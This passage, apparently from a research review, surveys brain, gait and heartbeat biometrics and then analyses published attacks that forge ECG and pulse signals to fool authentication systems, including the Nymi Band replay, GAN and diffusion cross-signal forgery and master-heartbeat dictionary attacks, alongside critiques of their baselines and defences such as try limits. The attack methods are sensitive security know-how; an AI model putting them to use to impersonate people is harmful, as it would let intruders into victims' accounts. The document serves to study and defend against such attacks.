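| First two sessions, tested on the third | 16 seconds | 0.68% | 10% | 16% | 20% |

Even with two enrolment sessions and 16 seconds of signal, the system rejected 20% of genuine attempts at a FAR of 0.01%. Fallahi and colleagues cite 5% as the maximum that standards allow. The figures in the table are averages over people, and individual results vary widely, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points for the 20% figure. The system probably recognises most people nearly every time and a few hardly ever.

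In June 2026, Fallahi and colleagues reduced the error with NeuroShield, a network they trained on recordings from 15,762 people in other collections and then adapted to the word-memory data. Its EER was 7.71% with one second of signal and 5.47% with four, compared with 10.25% and 6.22% for the earlier system. For a group of 30 people wearing a 14-electrode consumer headset, the EER was 14.75% with one second of signal, although their sessions were only hours or days apart. Recordings from people who came back for several sessions, which most EEG studies lack, improved the network more than recordings from additional people who came once.

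NeuroShield's impostors were all zero-effort, so these error rates don't measure how often forged brain signals would be accepted. They also don't apply to every kind of EEG test, as Tapal and Bagley's poor results with people at rest show.

### Gait

Researchers who study gait on video usually report rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the closest match in a database is the right person. This measures identification, so it isn't directly comparable to the EERs above.

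Gait recognition is close to solved in laboratories. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Gait Recognition* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2022) cites a rank-1 accuracy of 98.3% on an indoor collection of more than 10,000 people. Outdoors, the best systems at the time only just exceeded 70% on GREW, a collection of real-world video. Accuracy on GREW has since risen to 81.2%, according to *Gait Recognition via Collaborating Discriminative and Generative Diffusion Models* (2025), which also reports 78.3% on Gait3D, another collection filmed outside the laboratory. *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition* (2026) reports similar figures of 81.0% and 76.7%. Researchers were still using both collections in November 2026, when *DPAGait* (2026) described GREW as covering 26,000 people and Gait3D as covering 4,000 people filmed by 39 surveillance cameras.

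A gait recognition system can lose a third of its accuracy between laboratory video and real-world video. *Occluded Gait Recognition with Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives results for GaitBase, a widely used system from 2023. On laboratory video, its accuracy was 94.4% for people walking normally, 88.5% if they carried a bag and 68.7% if they wore a coat. On real-world video, it was 64.6% on the Gait3D dataset and 60.1% on the GREW dataset. Most gait recognition systems work from silhouettes, and a coat changes the silhouette even if the person's legs move the same way. Clothing is still a problem for newer systems. *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026) presents 64.8% in a clothing test as a strong result. Accuracy is even lower in low light, where no silhouette method in the 2025 comparison exceeded 27.3%.

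Motion sensors in phones and watches avoid problems with lighting and camera angle, and their published figures look excellent. *Prayer-Gait-Auth* (2026) cites one system with an EER of 0.94%. *SyncGait* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 99.84% in outdoor experiments where people swung a phone as they walked towards a delivery drone, and walking speed made little difference. But accuracy is less informative than the EER, because it depends on the mix of genuine and impostor attempts in the test.

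*MultiGait* (2026) gives the best reason for caution. It tested many ways of sensing gait, including radar and Wi-Fi, on the same people over several sessions. All of them could identify people well within a session, but existing recognition systems did not work reliably from one session to another. Some published results were also hard to reproduce. One radar system with a claimed accuracy of 89% on 12 people reached only 20.4% from one sensor position in the new tests, and 8.3% from two others, where it did no better than random guessing.

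### What changes a signal

For a long time, exercise seemed a serious obstacle to recognising people by their heartbeats. In one earlier study that Thiebaud and colleagues describe, a system that enrolled people at rest recognised only about 60% of them immediately after exertion, more than 90% a minute later and 96% after five minutes. In another, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 17.5% when people enrolled at rest and were tested during exercise. Exercise shortens each beat and changes its shape, making the P wave taller and the R peak lower.

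Thiebaud and colleagues compared heartbeats at rest with heartbeats at peak effort and got an EER of just 1.7%, even though the average heart rate had risen from 85 to 136 beats a minute. Their network had trained on exercise recordings from many other patients, so it had probably learned to ignore the changes exercise causes. However, the electrodes stayed in place between rest and peak, so the result reflects the effects of exercise but not those of recording on a different day.

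Electrode placement may well matter more than exercise. Thiebaud and colleagues also built a version of their system in which a single network took all eight leads as input. Its EER was 1.7% within a session but 16.4% across sessions. The better version used eight separate networks, one per lead, and averaged their scores. The single network probably did worse because moving the electrodes changes all the leads together, so a network given all of them can learn to identify people by how the electrodes were arranged that day.

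The same thing happens with brain signals. *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics* found that samples from the same session tended to cluster together, and lists hair growth, small shifts in the electrodes, stress and ageing among the possible causes. Changing to a different make of headset between enrolment and login raised the EER to about 12.5% for one pair of headsets and to between 39% and 44% for another. For the second pair, the training data included very few people who had worn both headsets, so more data might fix much of the problem.

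The heart changes over longer periods. Scagnetto's system put the right patient first in 78.5% of searches of the Boston data when the two ECGs were a year apart and in 64.3% when they were five years apart. In the Atlanta data, the figure fell from 68.6% to 55.6%. These were hospital patients, so the decline reflects illness and medication as well as ageing. A heart attack can permanently alter the QRS complex, and some common drugs slow the heart or delay the T wave. Healthy people's heartbeats may well stay recognisable for longer, but an authentication system also has to work for people who fall ill.

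Fatigue, excitement, fear and injury can alter a person's gait, according to *Deep Gait Recognition* (Sepas-Moghaddam and Etemad, 2021), which also describes an outdoor dataset of 122 people designed to test the effects of different shoes, surfaces and the passage of time. Shen and colleagues add heavy loads and diseases such as Parkinson's. They also point out that researchers have studied camera angle and clothing far more than changes in the movement itself, so the effect of new boots or a sprained ankle is less certain than the effect of a coat.

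A common proposal is to update the template after each successful login, so that it follows the slow changes. Both *A Key to Your Heart* and *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics* recommend this. It should help people who log in often, but it does nothing for someone who returns after a year. An impostor who gets in once could also shift the template towards their own signal.

### From prototypes to products

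The heart, brain and motion-sensor systems in these tests are research prototypes, partly because of their error rates. NIST allows at most one false match in 10,000, and at that limit the best EEG system rejected a fifth of genuine attempts. Scagnetto's ECG system rejected up to 28% at a looser limit of one false match in 1,000. Fallahi and colleagues estimate that EEG might approach the standards if developers trained it on 2,000 to 16,000 people, depending on the headset. NeuroShield has since trained on nearly 16,000 people, most of whom came for only one or two sessions, and does not yet meet the standards.

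Suitable sensors are already on sale, although people mostly buy them for other purposes. The hand-held monitor in *A Key to Your Heart* is a consumer health product. Fallahi and colleagues price a 14-electrode headset at $999 and a four-electrode one at about €270. When they kept only the electrodes matching each headset from their medical-grade recordings, the EER rose from 10.28% to 13.37% with 14 electrodes and 18.18% with four. Real consumer sensors may do worse, since this simulation reduced the number of electrodes but not their quality.

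Gait recognition by camera is probably closer to practical use. Sepas-Moghaddam and Etemad wrote in 2021 that deep learning had already led to real-world applications, and they named crime analysis as a suitable one. Investigators can use a ranked list of possible matches even if the first name is wrong a fifth of the time, whereas a login system has to accept or reject one person.

Users would also have to want such a system. After wearing the chest belt for a week, 12 of Lehmann and Buschek's 20 participants said they would be unlikely or very unlikely to wear an ECG tracker for identification, and four said they would be likely to.

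## What can an attacker do with a stolen heart recording?

For years, the companies selling heartbeat authentication said that nobody could copy a heartbeat. In 2015 the British bank Halifax was about to test the Nymi Band, a wristband that recognised its wearer by ECG. A Halifax director said a heartbeat pattern "cannot be replicated fraudulently" (Biometric Update, *Nymi to test biometric wristband at UK-based Halifax bank*). Nymi's founder also called the heartbeat impossible to spoof (PYMNTS, *Getting To The Heart Of Biometric Authentication*).

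*Broken Hearted* (Eberz, Patané and colleagues, 2017) tested these claims and fooled the band for most of the people whose recordings it used. Later attacks needed only one stolen heartbeat, or none, but they worked in simulations and not on a product.

### The attack on the Nymi Band

To unlock the band, the wearer touched its upper electrode with a finger of the other hand, and a phone app compared the ECG with the stored template. The band then stayed unlocked until someone opened the clasp. To use a stolen recording, an impostor therefore needed the band, the owner's phone and a way to get the recording past the heartbeat check.

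Eberz and colleagues recruited 41 people and recorded each with the band, a phone-based heart monitor and a medical monitor. They used the medical monitor in three ways: with adhesive electrodes on both arms, with electrodes on the right arm and left leg, and held in the hands. For every device except the band, they recovered the signal from an image of the plotted trace, as a thief with a photo of a hospital printout would have to.

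The researchers used data from about half the volunteers to learn how the devices differed, then tried to impersonate the other 21. They fed the signals into the band's electrodes with an ordinary audio player, so this was a presentation attack on a real product.

Differences between devices matter because an ECG measures the voltage between two points on the body. The same heartbeat produces a different signal when measured between wrist and finger than between arm and leg, and each device also processes the signal in its own way. A genuine recording of the right person from one device can therefore fail to match their template on another.

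Some of these differences are similar for everyone, so an attacker can learn them from other people. For each feature of the heartbeat, such as the height of the T wave, Eberz and colleagues looked for a rule of the form *ax + b* to convert its value on one device to its value on the band. If T waves were typically 20% lower on the band, for example, the rule would lower the victim's T wave by 20%. The researchers then built a new signal from the converted features. They derived the rules entirely from other volunteers' recordings, so the attacker did not need a recording of the victim made with the band.

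| Source of the recording | People impersonated, unconverted | People impersonated, converted |
|---|---|---|
| The band itself | 17 of 21 (81%) | – |
| Medical monitor, both arms | 5 of 18 (28%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| Phone-based monitor | 6 of 21 (29%) | 7 of 21 (33%) |
| Medical monitor, held in the hands | 0 of 21 | 5 of 21 (24%) |
| Medical monitor, right arm and left leg | 1 of 18 (6%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |
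| Any of the four sources other than the band | 9 of 21 (43%) | 13 of 21 (62%) |

Later papers quote either 50% or 62% as the success rate with converted signals. Both figures are in the paper. The 50% is the rate for the best single source, the recording from both arms. The 62% is the share of people who were impersonated with a recording from at least one of the four sources. *Heartbeats in the Wild*, for example, cites the 62% as the success rate for a signal from "any tracking device", which is too high for a thief who has only one recording.

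The 62% also includes successes that took more than one try. Eberz and colleagues made two to four versions of each converted signal, so an attacker with all four recordings had eight to sixteen tries. The band did not limit attempts. In a preliminary test on eight people, Nymi's matching software accepted about 26% of individual converted signals, which is a better guide to the chance of success per try.

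The paper does not give the band's false acceptance rate (FAR) for ordinary strangers, so we can't calculate the exact attacker lift. But in the same preliminary test, the software rejected every heartbeat signal built from standard values in the medical literature, so the successful forgeries must have depended heavily on details of the particular victim's heartbeat.

The 81% result is the most impressive but the hardest to achieve in practice, because it requires a recording from a Nymi Band. Eberz and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get one through a malicious app paired with the band, or by persuading the victim to try on the attacker's band. Nymi had already removed apps' access to raw ECG data from newer versions of its developer software. The researchers tested developer bands, not the consumer version released in September 2016, but they saw no structural reason the attack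 would fail on it.

They also made the band recordings just after the volunteers enrolled. Heart signals drift over months, so an old recording would probably work less well. With only 21 people, even the 62% figure is uncertain by about 20 points either way.

### Forging from a single heartbeat

*On the Vulnerability of ECG Verification to Online Presentation Attacks* (Karimian, Woodard and Forte, 2017) describes an attack that uses much less of the victim's ECG. It reshapes the attacker's own heartbeat to look like the victim's, using about one second of stolen ECG as a guide.

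The method treats a heartbeat as a sum of five smooth bumps, one for each of the P, Q, R, S and T waves, each with a position, height and width. Comparing the attacker's heartbeat with the stolen one shows how far to move and stretch the bumps. The attacker can then apply the same changes to one heartbeat after another and produce as much forged ECG as the system requires.

Karimian and colleagues tested this on recordings of 52 people from a public hospital database. Each person attacked all the others, which gave 52 × 51 = 2,652 pairs. A version simple enough to run on a cheap portable computer succeeded 96.7% of the time against a system that measures the individual waves, and 91.8% of the time against one that analyses the repeating pattern of the whole signal. A slower version, which fitted the bumps more carefully, reached 97.4% and 94.2%. (The paper's abstract attaches this last pair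 of figures to the wrong systems.)

The attack's success rates rose further, to 99.5% and 96.7% for the simple version, when the system judged several heartbeats at a time. Using more heartbeats helps honest users, but it also helped the forger here by averaging out the noise in the forgeries.

These rates are higher than those for the Nymi Band, but the test was easier for the attacker. The forgeries never passed through a sensor, and the stolen heartbeat came from the same database as the victim's template, so the attacker did not have to correct for differences between devices. The recordings averaged only two minutes, so changes in the heartbeat over days or weeks probably played little part. Karimian and colleagues also did not report how often their systems accepted the attackers' unaltered heartbeats, so it isn't clear how much of the success came from the forgery.

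### Why not simply replay the recording?

In Karimian and colleagues' attack, all the information that identifies the victim comes from the stolen ECG, so it is unclear why a thief who already has that recording would reshape another one.

An attacker would often have no reason to alter a stolen recording. If it comes from the same kind of device the system uses and the system doesn't check for replays, playing it back unchanged is simpler and probably works better. On the Nymi Band, unaltered recordings from the band itself succeeded more often than converted recordings from all the other devices combined.

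Conversion is more useful when the thief has a recording from the wrong device, such as a hospital monitor. Eberz and colleagues used it to impersonate four more people out of 21, though extra tries may explain some of that gain.

If a stolen recording is too short to replay, an attacker can reshape their own heartbeat to resemble the victim's. A login may require several seconds of ECG, and repeating a single stolen heartbeat would produce a suspiciously regular signal. The attacker's own heartbeat has natural variation in timing. Karimian and colleagues also added realistic noise to get past simple checks for fakes, but they did not test whether this worked.

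The two kinds of conversion are easy to confuse. The Nymi attack started with the victim's own ECG and corrected it for the device, but Wu and colleagues' review describes the attack as turning the attacker's ECG into the victim's.

### Attacking without a recording

An attacker may not need to steal a recording if the system allows enough guesses. *Replicating Your Heart* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that used only other people's heartbeats from a public database and the system's accept-or-reject decisions.

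The attack works because some strangers' heartbeats are similar enough to the target's for the system to accept them by mistake. The attacker sorts the public heartbeats into groups of similar shape and tries examples from different groups. When the system accepts one, the attacker tries more from that group. After eight acceptances, the attacker has a fair idea of which heartbeats the system will accept. The attacker then collects similar heartbeats and uses them to train a variational autoencoder, a generative model that learns to summarise examples in a few numbers and to turn such numbers into new examples.

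Gao and colleagues split 606 people from one database into 400 whose heartbeats the attacker could use and 206 for the system under attack. They chose five targets for whom the system's equal error rate (EER) ranged from 1% to 5%, and generated 5,000 forged heartbeats for each. The system accepted 87.8% to 99.2% of them, averaging 95%.

The system's detector for replayed recordings rejected real heartbeats with artificial noise added, but it let through at least 90.5% of the generated heartbeats for every target. Unlike replay, a generative model can therefore supply many signals that differ from one another in roughly the way real heartbeats do.

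But the 95% doesn't include the tries needed to collect eight acceptances. For the target with an EER of 1%, that took an average of 312 tries, compared with 1,158 when choosing heartbeats at random. For the target with an EER of 5%, it took an average of 107 tries, compared with 185 at random.

A limit on tries would make this attack much harder. Eight acceptances in 312 tries is about one in every 39. If every try had the same independent chance of success, a system that locked after five failures would give the attacker only about a 12% chance of getting in. NIST's looser limit of 50 failures would often let the attacker in once, but would usually stop them before an eighth acceptance.

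A stricter threshold would also help. The random search succeeded about once in 145 tries against the best-protected of the five targets, whereas NIST allows one false match in 10,000. The high error rates of ECG systems therefore make them less secure as well as less convenient.

Gao and colleagues' results also come from a simulation in which the attacker and defender used the same database. They had removed about 400 of the database's 1,012 people because those people's signals varied too much. Forgeries made from one device's recordings might work less well against another device, for the same reason that hospital recordings worked poorly against the Nymi Band.

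### Later attacks

Some of the Nymi researchers later studied how predictably signals change between devices and activities. In *When Your Fitness Tracker Betrays You* (Eberz, Lovisotto and colleagues, 2018), they recorded ECG, gait, eye movements, mouse movements and touchscreen use from 30 people. ECG and gait changed less predictably than the other three, which offers some protection because data stolen from a fitness tracker is harder to convert. However, the heights of the ECG waves were still relatively predictable.

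Karimian, Woodard and Forte (2020), in *ECG biometric*, reported a 45% higher success rate for converting signals between devices than earlier work, again in simulation. They also tested defences based on heart-rate variability and a separate pulse signal, which reduced the attack's success rate to zero. Garg and Karimian (2021), in *ECG Biometric Spoofing Using Adversarial Machine Learning*, used a GAN to forge a victim's ECG from a short sample. Krish and colleagues later forged ECGs from other signals, including a pulse measured from video.

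Heart recordings are also hard to keep secret because people make them mainly for medical reasons. Krish and colleagues cite more than 5,000 data breaches at healthcare organisations between 2009 and 2023, affecting over 400 million records, though many of these would not have included an ECG. *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* (2025) warns that even after names are removed from public collections, attackers can re-identify people by comparing their recordings with others from elsewhere.

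Even so, the same paper describes the ECG's natural variation as a protection against spoofing. *Unlocking with the Heart* (October 2026), a study of users' views on ECG authentication, still gave potential resistance to conventional spoofing as one reason for interest in it.

### What became of the Nymi Band

In a Canadian trial of the original band, more than 100 TD Bank customers, many of them bank employees, authorised contactless payments with their heartbeats, according to CIO's *Nymi Band uses your heartbeat to secure mobile payments*. Nymi later turned to workplaces, especially drug factories, where staff in protective clothing have to log in and sign records many times a day.

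By June 2018, the band identified its wearer by fingerprint, according to Biometric Update's *Werum partners with Nymi to continuously authenticate pharmaceutical employees*. It could still read an ECG. It is unclear whether the 2017 attack prompted the change; the reason may instead have been that a fingerprint sensor was quicker and more reliable.

According to the quick start guide for the Nymi Band 3.0, the band compares the wearer's fingerprint with a stored template and detects a heartbeat to make sure that someone is wearing it. Nymi says the band never stores or transmits the heartbeat. Without a stored heartbeat for comparison, the band can no longer use the ECG to identify its wearer, only to detect that it is on a living wrist. A stolen recording of the owner's heart would then be no more useful to an impostor than a recording of anyone else's.

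Nymi, now a subsidiary of the technology company Innominds, launched the Band 4 wearable in February 2025, and its customers include 14 of the 15 largest drug manufacturers. Workers log in once by fingerprint, and their heartbeat then keeps them logged in, according to Biometric Update's *Nymi integrates Fingerprint Cards sensor in latest multi-biometric wearable*.

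## Can a heartbeat be generated without a recording of the target's ECG?

Most of the ECG attacks described so far started with a recording of the target's heart. Researchers have since forged heart signals from a pulse measured at the wrist and from a video of the target's face, and one attack uses no information about the target. In published tests, these forgeries often got past the matching software within five or ten tries. But many of the tested systems also let in many strangers without any forgery, so it is often unclear how much the forgery helped.

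### One heart, several signals

Each heartbeat begins with an electrical impulse, which the ECG records. The heart muscle then contracts, shaking the chest and pushing blood into the arteries. A motion sensor on the chest can record the shaking as a seismocardiogram. The whole body also recoils slightly as the blood moves, which sensors in a bed, chair or scale can record as a ballistocardiogram. A fraction of a second later, the pulse wave reaches the wrist or finger, where a PPG sensor can detect it.

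These signals have almost the same rhythm because the same beats cause them. If two beats are 0.8 seconds apart in the ECG, they will be about 0.8 seconds apart in the pulse. Someone who has one signal therefore knows a good deal about the others.

The shape of the waves is harder to infer than their timing. The shape of an ECG depends on things like the tilt of the heart and the path of the current, which have little effect on the pulse at the wrist. *P2E-VQ* (2026), a paper on using ECGs to interpret PPG, points out that similar pulses can go with different ECG shapes in different people. A program that converts a pulse into an ECG has to fill in the missing details with typical ones. Whether the result fools a system depends on how much that system relies on those details.

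Medical researchers developed ways to convert pulse signals into ECGs because watches can measure the pulse all day, while an ECG is more useful for diagnosis. For example, *Translation from Wearable PPG to 12-Lead ECG* (Ji, Gao and Zhou, 2025) uses a diffusion model to generate a full hospital-style ECG from a wearable's pulse signal.

Designers of authentication systems use the same connection between the signals. *ECG-guided individual identification via PPG* (2025) uses ECGs to help train a system that identifies people by their pulse (PPG), on the grounds that both signals reflect the same cardiovascular system. Yet it also describes PPG as difficult to forge.

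### Forging a pulse from a video

The first attacks of this kind forged a pulse signal, not an ECG. In *Video is All You Need* (2022), Li, Chen and colleagues estimated the pulses of 56 people from a public collection of face videos. A pulse measured at the face has a different shape from one measured by a contact sensor, so they trained a GAN to convert the face signal into the contact signal. They left each victim's data out of the GAN's training.

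The researchers tested the forgeries on a copy of a published PPG system that judged single heartbeats and had an equal error rate (EER) of about 14%. When the people in the videos were at rest, the system accepted 14% of strangers' real pulses, 25% of the victims' unconverted video pulses and 40% of the converted ones. Averaging many converted heartbeats raised the figure to 61%, an attacker lift of 47 percentage points over strangers' real pulses. That lift is large, but a system that accepts 14% of strangers is not very secure to begin with.

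The videos were also unusually good, sharp and almost uncompressed, with the camera and a steady light about a metre from the face. Li and colleagues tried a second collection with heavily compressed videos, and none of the pulses recovered from it were good enough to fool the system. They suggest that an attacker could use videos from social media, but platforms compress uploads, and the experiments used no such videos.

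A companion study, *Hiding Your Signals* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), used averaged video pulses without the GAN and reported that the attack succeeded about 35% of the time on average. The risk varied widely between people, as the attack never worked on some victims but worked 98% of the time on one.

The companion study also tested a defence that adds a faint artificial pulse to a video before its owner publishes it. On 13 videos that had been especially useful to the attacker, this cut the success rate of the averaged pulses from 100% to about 6%. But the study didn't test an attacker who tried to undo the change, and people can't edit videos that someone else has taken of them.

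### BioForge: from one heart signal to another

Krish and colleagues extended the idea to ECGs and other heart signals in 2024, with an attack they call BioForge. Their attacker has a heart signal from the victim, but not the kind the system checks. The attacker can submit signals and see whether the system accepts them, but knows nothing about how the system works.

BioForge learns to convert pulse recordings into ECGs from a set of pulse recordings and a separate set of ECGs, which may come from different people. It does not need pairs of signals recorded from the same person at the same time, which would be the obvious training data for a converter.

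It does this with two generators, G, which turns a pulse into an ECG, and F, which turns an ECG into a pulse. As in any GAN, discriminators push both generators to produce realistic signals. But G could meet that requirement by producing the same realistic ECG for everybody, so Krish and colleagues also penalise the generators if a round trip changes the signal, that is, if F(G(pulse)) differs from the original pulse or G(F(ECG)) differs from the original ECG. G can keep this penalty low only if its ECG retains enough detail for F to recover the original pulse.

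The round trip can't ensure that those details are correct. If G gave Alice an ECG like Bob's and Bob one like Alice's, F could learn to reverse the swap and the penalty would stay low. To preserve what is personal, Krish and colleagues added another training rule that rewards the generators for representing signals from the same person similarly and signals from different people differently.

They used seven public collections of recordings:

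| Collection | People | Signals | Length of each recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIDMC | 53 intensive-care patients | Pulse, ECG | 8 minutes |
| CAPNO | 42 hospital patients | Pulse, ECG | 8 minutes |
| DALIA | 15 people with wearables | Pulse, ECG | About 2 hours |
| WESAD | 15 people with wearables | Pulse, ECG | About 1 hour |
| CEBSDB | 20 volunteers | Chest vibration, ECG | About 5 minutes |
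| BedBased | 40 volunteers | Whole-body vibration, pulse, ECG | About 7 minutes |
| MAHNOB-HCI | 27 volunteers | Face video, ECG | Several sessions |

Krish and colleagues attacked 11 authentication systems that they had rebuilt from published descriptions or code. Four used the ECG, two the pulse, two chest vibration and two whole-body vibration, and one combined whole-body vibration with the ECG.

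Krish and colleagues gave the attacker ten tries at each person's account, making each forgery from a different piece of the victim's source signal. For most combinations of ECG system and collection, the system accepted at least one of the ten forgeries more than 50% of the time. In some cases, forgeries were accepted nearly as often as the victim's real signal. Forged pulse and vibration signals also often succeeded more than 50% of the time.

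The generated ECGs followed the victim's rhythm fairly closely, with an average heart-rate error of 0.8 to 8.4 beats a minute depending on the collection. They also copied faults in the source pulse recordings, including a spurious extra beat in one example.

Developers often propose combining two signals so that an attacker has to forge both. This doesn't help much if both come from the heart, because an attacker can use one stolen signal to generate the other. To attack the system that combined the ECG with whole-body vibration, Krish and colleagues generated both signals from the pulse, and they succeeded 80% of the time within ten tries.

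In the main experiments, the generators had trained on earlier recordings of the people being impersonated, which made the test easier than a real attack on a stranger. Krish and colleagues partly addressed this by impersonating people in the WESAD collection with generators trained only on other collections. These forgeries still fooled the systems, and it made little difference whether the training data came from the same kind of wearable or from hospital equipment.

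### How much of a heartbeat can a camera see?

Krish and colleagues also used face videos alone, estimating a pulse from each video in the MAHNOB-HCI collection and converting it into an ECG. Most of the ECG systems again accepted a forgery within ten tries more than half the time.

This is surprising, because later work suggests that an ordinary camera captures hardly anything personal about the shape of a single pulse. In *Template Collapse and Information-Theoretic Limits in Camera rPPG Pulse Morphology Restoration*, Ben Ahmed (2026) tried 16 kinds of model on videos of 153 people. None recovered person-specific pulse shapes, and they mostly produced something close to the average human pulse.

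Ben Ahmed shows that the usual measure of success can hide this failure. Researchers normally report how closely the reconstructed pulse correlates with the real one, where 1 is a perfect match. But heartbeats look so alike that giving everybody the same average pulse scores 0.77. One of the 16 models scored 0.90, yet its outputs for different people had a correlation of 0.996 with each other, compared with only 0.60 for different people's real pulses. The correlations of 0.96 to 1.00 that Li and colleagues reported for their converted pulses are therefore, on their own, weak evidence that the GAN had recovered anything specific to each person.

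Ben Ahmed, the paper's only author, works for a company and tested the models on only 27 people, so the results are not conclusive. A video may also contain personal information that a single beat does not, such as a person's usual heart rate and how it varies. *Biometric Authentication Based on Enhanced Remote Photoplethysmography Signal Morphology* (2024) proposes using the pulse in face video as a biometric, and Ben Ahmed cites an EER of 2.16% for such a system on 100 people. Telling people apart is easier than reconstructing the full wave because it requires only some consistent difference between them.

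The video attacks could have succeeded for at least two reasons. The forgeries may contain enough of the victim's own heartbeat to match the template, or they may resemble a typical heartbeat that the systems would accept for many people. Submitting forgeries made from Alice's video under Bob's name could separate these explanations. If they worked as often for Bob as for Alice, the video would have contributed nothing specific to Alice. Neither Li and colleagues nor Krish and colleagues report this comparison. Li and colleagues did compare their forgeries with strangers' real pulses, but a smoothed, average-looking pulse might do better than those without resembling the victim's.

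### A diffusion model

*Cross Signal Attacks Against Cardiovascular Authentication Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the GAN with a diffusion model and generated both ECG and PPG signals. It treated the systems under attack as black boxes, and also tested whether a pulse taken from video could get past ECG authentication. On average across all the systems, the attack succeeded within five tries 45% of the time.

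This looks better than BioForge, which needed ten tries to pass 50%, but the two results come from different tests, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the diffusion model. Still, two separate teams using different kinds of generator have found the same weakness.

Some designers still don't plan for generated signals. *PPG as a Bridge* (2026) describes a system that compares the pulse measured by a wearable with the pulse measured by a phone. Its developers considered thieves who present their own pulse or replay an old recording, but assumed that attackers cannot control a pulse signal precisely. To check this, they asked volunteers to match another person's heart rate by breathing deeply or moving about. That is a reasonable test of what people can do with their own bodies, but it doesn't cover an attacker who generates the signal with software.

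### A heartbeat that fits many people

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim can try a list of common passwords. Researchers have built similar "dictionary attacks" against fingerprint, face and voice recognition, using artificial samples that each match many people. Zhang, Li and colleagues built one for heartbeats in *A novel dictionary attack on ECG authentication system using adversarial optimization* (2025), having earlier explored the idea in *Exploring the Vulnerability of ECG-Based Authentication Systems Through A Dictionary Attack Approach*.

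The attack works because matching software scores some people's heartbeats as unusually similar. Zhang and colleagues looked for a large group of such people in a public collection and chose a real heartbeat that already resembled many others. They then changed it in small steps, each making it more similar to the group. The resulting "master" heartbeat belongs to nobody but is close to many people's templates.

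They built the master heartbeats from recordings of 58 people and tested them on 232 others from the same collection, with the three systems set to a nominal false acceptance rate (FAR) of 1%.

| System | EER | Users matched by the starting heartbeat | Users matched by the master heartbeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-ECG | 5.4% | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| EDITH | 2.7–3.0% | 9.9% | 23.7% |
| ECGIoT | 2.1% | 6.5% | 27.6% |

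Zhang and colleagues report that a single try with a master heartbeat got into the accounts of about 20% of users on average. They then made five master heartbeats for each system, each aimed at a different group of people. With five tries, the attack got into the accounts of 62% of users on ECGIoT, the most vulnerable of the three systems.

Altering the starting heartbeats raised the share of users they matched by 14 to 21 percentage points. Even unaltered, they matched far more than 1% of users, partly because Zhang and colleagues had picked ones that resembled many people. The thresholds may also have been too loose for this collection, because Zhang and colleagues set them using recordings from electrodes on the wrists, whereas the targets' recordings came from electrodes on the chest and limbs. The true FAR for ordinary strangers may therefore have been above 1%.

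The results were weaker on two smaller collections. In one, which had only 14 people to attack, the master heartbeat for EDITH matched one person, the same number as the starting heartbeat.

The attack needs no data about the victim, but it does need the system's neural network, which the attacker uses to work out which changes will raise the score. In five of the six combinations tested, a master heartbeat made for one system matched fewer than 1% of users on another. In the sixth it matched 18.5%, probably because ECGIoT's network is a modified version of Deep-ECG's. A manufacturer that kept its network secret would be better protected against this attack, but only until someone extracted the network from a device.

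This kind of attack is unlikely to get into one particular person's account, since it fails for most people. It works better for a thief who has a hundred stolen watches and doesn't care whose they are. At a 20% success rate, the thief could expect to open about 20 of them with one try each, so limiting the number of tries would not prevent this.

Zhang and colleagues call a FAR of 1% the most stringent setting, but NIST's limit is a hundred times stricter. A threshold that met NIST's limit would presumably stop many of the master heartbeats, but it would also reject more genuine users. At a FAR of 1%, the three systems already rejected between 8% and 20% of them.

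### What the success rates mean for a single try

The studies count tries differently, so their headline figures are not directly comparable. If every try had the same independent chance of success, the formula for repeated tries would give these rates:

| Attack | What the attacker has from the victim | Reported success | Success per try, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioForge, most ECG systems | Pulse recording or face video | Over 50% in ten tries | Over 6.7% |
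| BioForge, ECG and body vibration combined | Pulse recording | 80% in ten tries | 14.9% |
| Diffusion model (2026) | Another heart signal or face video | 45% in five tries | 11.3% |
| Dictionary attack (2025), ECGIoT | Nothing | 62% in five tries | 17.6% |

The success rates per try are much less alarming than the headlines, so locking an account after a few failures would probably help a lot. At 6.7% per try, an attacker limited to three tries would succeed about 19% of the time.

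But the tries are probably not independent, because some people are much easier to impersonate than others. Suppose the system accepts every forgery for half of the users and none for the other half. Then half of the attacks succeed within ten tries, but all of those succeed on the first try, so a limit of three tries protects nobody. Li and colleagues' success rates ranged from 0% to 98% for different victims, which suggests that real systems may behave somewhat like this.

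Converting a success rate over several tries into a rate per try can be misleading. In the dictionary attack, 62% success within five tries converts to 17.6% per try if the tries are independent, but the best single master heartbeat for ECGIoT matched 27.6% of users. Five independent master heartbeats that good would together have matched about 80%. The actual five probably matched some of the same users, and those aimed at smaller groups probably matched fewer people.

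### Would a stranger have got in anyway?

The biggest weakness in the BioForge results is the lack of a fair baseline. Krish and colleagues set each system's threshold at its EER, so the system would accept that share of strangers on a single try. They gave the forger ten tries but did not report how often a stranger would get in with ten. Instead, they point out that the forger's success rate over ten tries often exceeded the EER, which is a rate for one try.

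A rough baseline is easy to calculate if the stranger's tries are independent:

| EER | Chance that a stranger gets in within ten tries |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 3% | 26% |
| 8% | 57% |
| 17% | 84% |

Krish and colleagues' three neural-network ECG systems had EERs of 1% to 17%, so these rows cover the whole range. A forger who succeeds more than half the time has clearly gained a great deal against a system with an EER of 1%, but might do no better than a stranger who keeps trying against one with an EER of 8%.

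The true baseline is probably lower than these figures, because repeated tries by the same stranger are not independent. So the forgeries may well have helped even against the weaker systems, but the paper doesn't show by how much.

The 80% success rate against the combined system is particularly hard to interpret. The paper reports an EER of 13.29% for that system, at which at least one of ten independent tries by strangers would succeed 76% of the time. The paper reports the same EER for a system that uses only chest vibration, so it may be a copying error. The argument that one heart signal can be used to forge another still holds, but the 80% figure supports it less than it seems to.

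How far the diffusion attack's 45% exceeds the success rate of strangers also depends on the false acceptance rate (FAR). With five independent tries, strangers would get in about 5% of the time at a FAR of 1%, but 34% of the time at a FAR of 8%.

### From software to a real device

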